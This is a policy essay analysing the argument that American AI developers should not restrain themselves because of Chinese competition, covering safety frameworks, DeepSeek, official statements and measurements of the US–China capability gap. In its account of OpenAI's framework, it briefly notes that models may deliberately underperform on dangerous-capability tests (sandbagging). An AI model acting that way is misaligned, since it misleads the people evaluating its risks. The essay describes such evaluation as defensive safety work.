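# The China competition argument against unilateral restraint by American AI developers

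## Safety frameworks and the arrival of DeepSeek

The China competition argument holds that the American companies building the most capable AI systems should not slow or limit their work for safety's sake, because Chinese rivals would not do the same and would take the lead. American officials, investors and executives have made versions of it for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The argument gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. It came up again in September 2026, when the heads of leading American developers called for slower progress.

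The argument contrasts the safety policies of American developers with the speed of Chinese developers.

### Models, compute and weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and software adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called model weights, to improve its predictions. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training and running a model both take compute, or computing power, most of it from specialised chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached.

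OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep the weights of their best models private and let customers send requests over the internet, so the companies can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses those controls over it and cannot recall it.

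### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on models acting autonomously. They center on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer puts safeguards in place, such as filters, access limits, monitoring, and security against theft.

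Anthropic published the earliest framework. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have since written their own. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

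OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has a fairly typical structure, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI looks for routes to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its testers try to draw out a model's full abilities during development and before release. Some models may deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Where OpenAI cannot get round this, the framework calls for replacing the test score with a cautious upper estimate.

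Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can carry out whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets automatically. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs strong security while OpenAI develops it and protections against misuse before outsiders get it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

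The result can be an ordinary release, a restricted one, or a pause. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical cybersecurity level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company tightened its security, paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The rules are also changing, and OpenAI was already rewriting the framework eleven days after its August statement on Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*,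 2026).

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy attached lists of required controls to numbered AI Safety Levels. The current version, 3.4 of July 2026, mainly requires a convincing written case that the risk is under control. This is more flexible but leaves more room to argue about what counts as convincing. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what competitors do.

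### From test to safeguard: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under the earlier version of its policy, is a well-documented case of a model near a threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the company's account.

The threshold was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger protections if a model crossed the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it.

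No laboratory can test this ability by having someone build a weapon with a model's help, so Anthropic used proxy tasks, which call on related skills, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was sufficiently far below the threshold, though it had improved somewhat on the biological proxy tasks. Anthropic expected the next models to come close and began preparing stronger protections before it knew whether it would need them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in red-teaming was more worrying. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

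Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but concluded that it could no longer rule this out. It noted that such judgments take longer as models get nearer to a threshold. It released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that they were unnecessary. It also determined that the model did not need the next, stricter level of protections.

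Some of the protections were against misuse. Separate AI models, which Anthropic calls classifiers, scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that reliably get past a model's refusals. Anthropic also monitored traffic after the fact, paid outsiders who found jailbreaks, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. The protections required some extra computing for every request and blocked some requests from people with legitimate purposes.

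Other protections guarded against theft, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

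This is Anthropic's own account, and the company withheld details of the weapons scenarios to avoid encouraging anyone. Outsiders can follow the procedure from the document but not judge how close Opus 4 came to the threshold.

### Laws that call for a framework

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have since made part of the practice mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) presents this figure alongside the companies' own thresholds. Companies may sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU requirements, and the code also calls for a safety framework.

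The companies have mostly responded by publishing extra documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its main policy as voluntary.

### What DeepSeek released

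Few people outside the field had heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek when it released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any given piece of text, which saves a great deal of compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it trailed both on factual questions in English.

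R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it was trained. Starting from the base version of V3, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. The model tried problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and received a reward when its final answer was right and in the required format. This stage used no worked solutions written by people. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek produced R1 by adding further stages of training, some of which used examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

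Many researchers found R1 comparable to o1, and unlike o1 it was open-weight. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and adapt the model, including commercially. It did not release the training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) does not count the models as truly open source. Whether DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models was soon disputed.

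### The $6 million figure

The most widely repeated number was the cost of training, usually given as $6 million. It comes from a table in the V3 report, where the hours of chip time are multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
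| Extending how much text the model can handle at once | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training to make it follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, algorithms and data. Because the figure is chip time at a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek paid for its own cluster of 2,048 chips. R1, the January model, took additional training on top of V3's, which DeepSeek accounted for separately, although popular accounts often give the $6 million as the cost of R1.

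Even so, the number was low. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model of similar or somewhat lower performance, took 30.84 million chip hours on the more powerful H100, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is about eleven times V3's total. Some accounts put DeepSeek's costs at a fiftieth of those of comparable models, which would imply that each of those models cost roughly $280 million. The comparison with Llama does not support a ratio that large. The arithmetic in the table is easy to check, but some observers doubted the hours, which DeepSeek reported itself.

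### How markets and Washington reacted

On 27 January, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risks. Investors worried that the industry might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips if a strong model needed so little compute. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit in 1957 before any American one. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

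Donald Trump took office on 20 January, the day R1 appeared, and revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, the same day. Among other things, the order had set reporting requirements for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. David Sacks, the new White House adviser on AI, soon said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump can hardly have revoked the order in response to a model released that day, so R1 served as a justification after the fact. The companies' own frameworks did not depend on the order and stayed in place.

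## The argument, premise by premise

People who make the China competition argument rarely state it in full. A president may say only that America leads and wants to stay ahead, and an investor only that China must not win. The argument in its strongest form, with the missing steps filled in, has six premises.

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. Safety frameworks cost American developers time.
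3. The time lost would let Chinese developers draw level or pass.
4. Chinese developers would not restrain themselves in return.
5. No cheaper means would keep the American lead.
6. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers that restraint guards against.

So American developers should not restrain themselves alone.

Restraint here means delaying, limiting or stopping the training or release of a model for safety reasons. It is unilateral when one developer, or one country's developers, would do it regardless of what rivals did. The conclusion rules out only unilateral restraint, so someone could accept all six premises and still want an agreement that binds both the United States and China.

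### How the premises fit together

Premises 1 to 3 concern the American lead, which is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. A company with a year's lead can spend an extra month on testing and stay ahead, while a company with a few weeks' lead may fall behind. But premise 3 does not follow from the first two. A month's delay by one company shortens the American lead by a month only if Chinese developers keep progressing at the same rate and no other American company keeps advancing the most capable models.

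Premise 4 rules out American caution leading to Chinese caution. Premise 5 rules out protecting the lead in some other way, such as by keeping advanced chips from China or guarding models against theft. If such a measure added more months to the lead than restraint used up, America could exercise restraint without shrinking its lead.

Premise 6 compares two harms. Suppose restraint raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *p* and lowers the chance of an AI disaster by *r*. Let *W* be how bad a Chinese lead would be and *D* how bad the disaster would be. The argument succeeds if *p* × *W* is greater than *r* × *D*.

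This helps the argument's defenders in two ways. They do not have to prove that restraint would lose the race, because a small *p* is enough if *W* is enormous. They can also argue that *r* is small, because if Chinese developers build the same dangerous model a few months later, American caution only postpones the danger.

But people who fear that AI could escape human control think *D* is enormous too. The argument then depends on *p* and *r*, which vary with the kind of restraint. Two weeks of testing would hardly change the chance of a Chinese lead, whereas a year without training might change it a great deal.

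### From Andreessen's essay to the Action Plan

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen used these fears to argue against restraint in general.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) dismissed four common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepted a fifth, that AI will help people do bad things, but thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with this. He named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk. His remedy was Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose". He argued that companies large and small should build AI as fast as they can, and that government and industry should together drive American and Western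 AI to global dominance, even inside China.

In the passage on China, Andreessen relies almost entirely on premise 6. He describes the Chinese government's plans for AI as population control at home and abroad, but he does not estimate there how far behind China was or how much time any safety measure would take. Earlier in the essay, he argues that nobody can contain AI because it is only mathematics and code. If that is right, it is hard to see how America could stay dominant for long. Andreessen also had a financial interest in the question, since his firm invests in AI companies.

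David Sacks supplied some of the missing premises after R1 came out. In his post against President Biden's order, he wrote "(Obviously not.)" about whether China would restrict its companies in the same way, which is premise 4, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. Fortune (2025) pointed out in its report on the post that China did have AI rules of its own. PC Gamer reported that Sacks, while calling for fewer American rules, also put Chinese models "maybe" three to six months behind, which is premise 1. The White House later explained that he meant models, not chips.

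Sacks's example gives little support to premise 2. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the repeal ended developers' duty to report their safety test results to the government. Reporting takes staff time, but it does not by itself delay a release. It could endanger the lead only if it used up a large part of those three to six months.

In July 2025 the argument became government policy with *America's AI Action Plan*. In its opening lines, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), the administration said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and should win it as it had won the space race. The body of the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with cutting "red tape". The administration told agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective, but added that the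 federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent" laws.

Yet the same plan contains a good deal of safety work. The administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposed research on understanding and controlling models. It also asked CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, to work with developers on evaluating the most advanced systems for help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It reasoned that because America leads, the risks in its models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. So the administration treated the lead as a reason to test American models early as well as to deregulate. Companies test for much the same dangers under their own frameworks.

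### The cancelled signing

The clearest case of the argument affecting a decision came in May 2026, when the White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), the draft told agencies to strengthen federal network defences and set up a voluntary process for the government to look at new models before release. The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing on 21 May, but cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington, as Lawfare reported.

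Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken with him between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Some of Nextgov's anonymous sources said that several chief executives could not attend, so competition with China may not have been the only reason the order was derailed.

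Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed a similar order without a ceremony on 2 June. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, found that the main change from the draft was in timing. The draft had provided for government testing 90 days before a model's public release, and the signed order cut this to 30. Testing was voluntary in both versions.

A 90-day wait would matter if China were only three to six months behind and every leading company took part. The draft's wait is therefore a much better example for premise 2 than the Biden order, and cutting it to 30 days was sensible. But companies could have declined to take part, or perhaps done other work on the model during the 90 days, so the draft would not necessarily have delayed a release by three months.

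Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the argument overlooks that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years, and that its companies largely caught up over the same period. When China's rules on generative AI arrived in 2023, some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on such products. The rules slowed companies down, but capital, researchers and computing power mattered more. Sheehan does not claim that regulation helped China, and he adds that American companies have since regained some of their advantage. The comparison is a strong reply to the claim that any regulation would let China win the AI race, but a weaker one to the worry about long delays at the frontier, since a follower can learn from the leader's published work while it waits.

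### The replies to the slowdown calls

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a strong version of premise 6. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He seems to have been aiming the remark at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, not at AI developers. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the growth in its models' abilities so that safety work could keep up, and several rival chief executives backed him.

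*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) collects Trump's replies. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins," called the companies' concerns a hoax, and questioned why business leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. The first remark is about China, and the others are about whether the danger is real and whether the companies are sincere.

Sacks, by then chairman of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that he supported companies slowing down if they found their unreleased models frightening enough, but told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from newer ones. In a longer extract in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he also argued that customers want reliable models, so trading some power for predictability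 is good business.

Sacks, one of the best-known advocates of the China competition argument, was telling American companies that they were free to restrain themselves alone, which is nearly the opposite of that argument. The Free Beacon's editors agreed with him, and then warned that slowing down together with China would give away the American edge. But if OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop for three months, the American lead would suffer as much as if a law had stopped them. Sacks's position makes sense if he expects voluntary delays to be short, or if his real objection to regulation has little to do with China.

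Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the government should not exempt AI developers from liability as part of a slowdown. He said that holding them responsible for what they build was the best safeguard, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Liability is also a legal constraint, and a company that fears being sued may delay a release. At the same hearing, he said it was very important to keep advanced chips out of other countries' hands, as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. This is in tension with premise 5, because restricting access to chips is another way to protect the lead.

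Elliot Leavy made a fuller case against the slowdown in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). He described two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thought Amodei's plan threatened both, because it called for tests before release and for an owner able to withdraw a faulty model, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. He also thought China was already ahead in open-weight models. On that view, premise 1 is too weak, but the race is for users as well as ability.

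On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) also quoted him saying that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful handling. Opposition to global rules does not follow from the six premises, because global rules would bind China as well, so accepting them would not be unilateral restraint. Someone could still object that China would sign and then cheat, but that objection is about verification.

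### Frameworks, laws and pauses

These statements target different kinds of restraint. A voluntary framework applies only to the company that adopts it, while a law binds every developer within its reach. A pause, whether voluntary or ordered, temporarily stops training or release. People often treat a case against one as a case against all three, but the case against each relies most on different premises.

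| Target | What an opponent has to show on time | What an opponent has to show on China |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Tests and safeguards delay releases, and other American companies do not fill the gap | Chinese developers lack comparable policies and would not adopt them |
| Binding law | The law costs time beyond what companies already spend under their own frameworks | Chinese law does not impose a similar burden |
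| Pause | Premise 2 is true by definition, so the length of the pause matters | Chinese developers would carry on at full speed |

The argument works against a framework only if all six premises hold, and premises 2 and 3 are the hardest to establish. A company can run many of its tests while it is still developing a model. Even if it loses a few weeks, the company that gains may also be American, which would leave the country's lead unchanged. Companies also have commercial reasons to follow a framework, such as the customer demand for reliability that Sacks described.

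A law would bind the leading American companies at the same time, which makes premise 3 easier to defend. But whether premise 2 holds then depends on what the law demands. California's SB 53 probably causes little delay, since most large developers already had the framework it calls for. A law that required a government licence before each release could add months. Sacks told an interviewer in January 2026 that America could lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, according to Fortune (2026). His concern was the burden of meeting many conflicting rules, which a single federal law might reduce.

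The argument is strongest against a long pause by American developers alone. Such a pause would clearly delay them, so the remaining questions are how long it would last, how large their lead over Chinese developers is, and what those developers would do in the meantime.

Most of the officials' statements are about law or government review. Sacks attacked a presidential order in 2025 and state laws in 2026. The Action Plan targeted state and federal rules, and Trump objected to a voluntary government review in May and to international regulation in November. The September replies concerned a slowdown, but much of the anger was about the rules and exemptions that might come with it. None of these officials attacked a company for having a safety framework. Garekar recounts that the administration imposed a delay itself in June 2026, when it used export control law to block Anthropic's Mythos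 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

### Accelerationists and reluctant racers

Two groups use the argument. Accelerationists think restraint would be a mistake even without competition from China, because the dangers are exaggerated or the benefits of speed are very large. Reluctant racers think the dangers are real and restraint is right, but that a country acting alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

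A reluctant racer would accept limits if China reliably accepted the same ones, while an accelerationist would still refuse, which is one way to tell them apart.

Andreessen is an accelerationist. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error" because he thinks a computer program has no goals or wishes of its own. The six premises give him an additional reason to want companies to build as fast as they can, but he would want this even without the argument about China. So evidence against premise 4, such as proof that Chinese developers were slowing down, should not change his mind.

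For someone who races reluctantly, the whole argument depends on the six premises. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race and asked whether humanity could avoid destroying itself along the way. Amodei now holds that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, and wants common standards among democracies and talks with China.

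Officials are harder to classify. Trump's talk of a hoax and his opposition to global rules are accelerationist, but in Shenzhen he also asked for care. Bessent has moved between the two positions. In early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

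### The critics' version

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He defines it as the view that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He finds three assumptions behind this view and rejects them all.

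One assumption, which Abiri calls the durable lead assumption, is that a burst of speed produces a lasting advantage. He replies that AI abilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Another, which he calls the low drag assumption, is that removing rules speeds up innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The last is that deregulation brings a net strategic benefit. Abiri thinks deregulation makes a country less safe, at first through cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, later through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody can control.

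This is a largely fair account of what officials say about regulation. The Action Plan links American leadership to removing rules, and Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for calling off a voluntary review. Abiri's assumptions roughly match premises 2, 3 and 6.

Abiri's three assumptions are a less fair account of the argument at its best. Few people who worry about China believe that every reduction in risk, however large, is worth less than a month of speed. The same Action Plan backs testing of advanced models, and would require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The assumptions also leave out premises 4 and 5, which a reluctant racer relies on most. A reluctant racer doesn't need a durable lead either, since someone who expects a few critical years might think a slight lead during them is enough.

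Abiri's evidence on the performance gap also supports both sides. If abilities spread within months, a lead is worth less, but a short delay is more likely to lose it. His figure for the gap is a difference in scores, which does not translate directly into months, and it predates the recovery in the American position that Sheehan describes. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on innovation concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is some reason to doubt that every AI rule is ruinous, but environmental rules seldom make a company hold back a finished product while a rival catches up.

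His title describes what happens when both countries reason this way. Each treats the other's speed as a reason to drop its own safeguards, and both become less safe. A reluctant racer could accept this and still ask who should slow down first.

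## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Premise 1 is that Chinese developers are close behind American ones, but its supporters disagree about how close. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia, has described China as "just nanoseconds behind", while David Sacks has put the American lead at "only six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours. Most measurements are closer to Sacks's figure.

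### Ways to measure a lead

Time is the most useful measure of the gap for this argument, because a safety delay is also measured in time. Analysts measure the lead by estimating how many months ago the best American model was only as good as today's best Chinese model. How long China will take to match today's best American model is a forecast, and it will differ from that figure if either side speeds up.

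Another measure is the difference in scores on a given day. It is easy to calculate, but converting it to a lag in months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

The compute ratio compares the resources available to each side. Shares of revenue and users measure success with customers, which depends on price as well as the models' ability.

### How 2.7% can mean six months

The most quoted score gap comes from Stanford University's AI Index 2026. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed 2.0, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, by 39 points, or 2.7% (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023, the gap was more than 300 points.

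The 39-point gap equals about six and a half months of progress at the rate the best American rating has risen. According to The Next Web (2026), that rating went from a little over 1,300 in May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 led, to 1,503 in March 2026. That is about 200 points in 34 months, or six points a month.

The American model's 39-point lead over the Chinese model on Arena means people would choose the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Expressing that lead as 2.7% is close to meaningless, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, its predictions about which model people prefer would stay the same, but the gap would become 8.4%.

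The conversion to months is also rough. Arena's ratings shift as new models join, and its voters pick the answers they like, so the ratings may be a poor measure of ability on hard technical work.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag in months. It combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than it did, treating scores within one point as equal.

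By this method, with scores up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never less than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. American models led the index throughout.

In Epoch AI's 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model clearly above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. By this method, K2.6 was five months behind.

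The score gap implies a similar lag. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March, was 6.1 points ahead of K2.6. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 6.1 points is a little over five months of progress. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost eight points, or more than six months at the same rate. Counting back from K2.6's release still gave a lag of five months.

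These figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to more than nine months of progress at the usual rate. Some of the error probably shifts American scores in the same direction, so the gap may be known more precisely than either score, but a change of a month or two in the gap could easily be noise.

Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January at four months, up from three in their October 2025 analysis. But the average score gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. A stricter rule for what counts as a match raised the estimated lag from four months to six.

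### What government testers found

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used a scoring method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the question is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimated the abilities from results on all the questions, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then scaled them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

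The size of the gap varied a lot from test to test.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
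| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests alone therefore changed the estimated gap by six months. CAISI is part of the American government and may not be neutral, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

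CAISI's other evaluations also put Chinese models behind the leading American ones. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. In July 2026 it called GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, probably the best open-weight model at its release. It placed both behind the American frontier.

The British government's AI Security Institute estimated a somewhat shorter lag. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, its estimate was six to ten months. This is the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the same institute made both estimates, but the ranges overlap.

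Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the strongest challenge to the idea of a clear American lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, on 12. But a joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind on hacking ability, Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations. Both results can be right, since the six-month estimate is only about hacking.

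### Where six and a half months and 16 to 1 come from

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that China's best models were six and a half months behind America's and that America had about 16 times as much AI compute. It added that, based on compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces these figures to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which based its analysis on Epoch's index. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar figures of six to seven months now and 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones.

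Epoch's estimate of a seven-month gap and IFP's of six and a half months come from the same index, so their closeness proves little. CAISI's estimate of eight months is better confirmation because it comes from a separate set of tests.

The 13-month figure is a calculation of how far Chinese models would trail if Chinese companies had to rely on their own compute. Ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of the compute ratio adds about the same number of months to the gap. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so a 13-month gap means each doubling adds a little over three months. The actual gap of six and a half months is what a ratio of only 4 to 1 would produce, and IFP attributes the difference mainly to Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models.

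Heffernan describes the 16 to 1 ratio as a comparison of training compute, while 80,000 Hours presents it as a comparison of all AI compute. Other ratios measure different things.

| What the ratio compares | American to Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips each country makes | about 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's expected output in 2026 | more than 25 to 1 | Epoch AI |
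| Training compute | about 16 to 1 | IFP, in Heffernan |
| Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 against that of MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together | more than 10 to 1 | Epoch AI |

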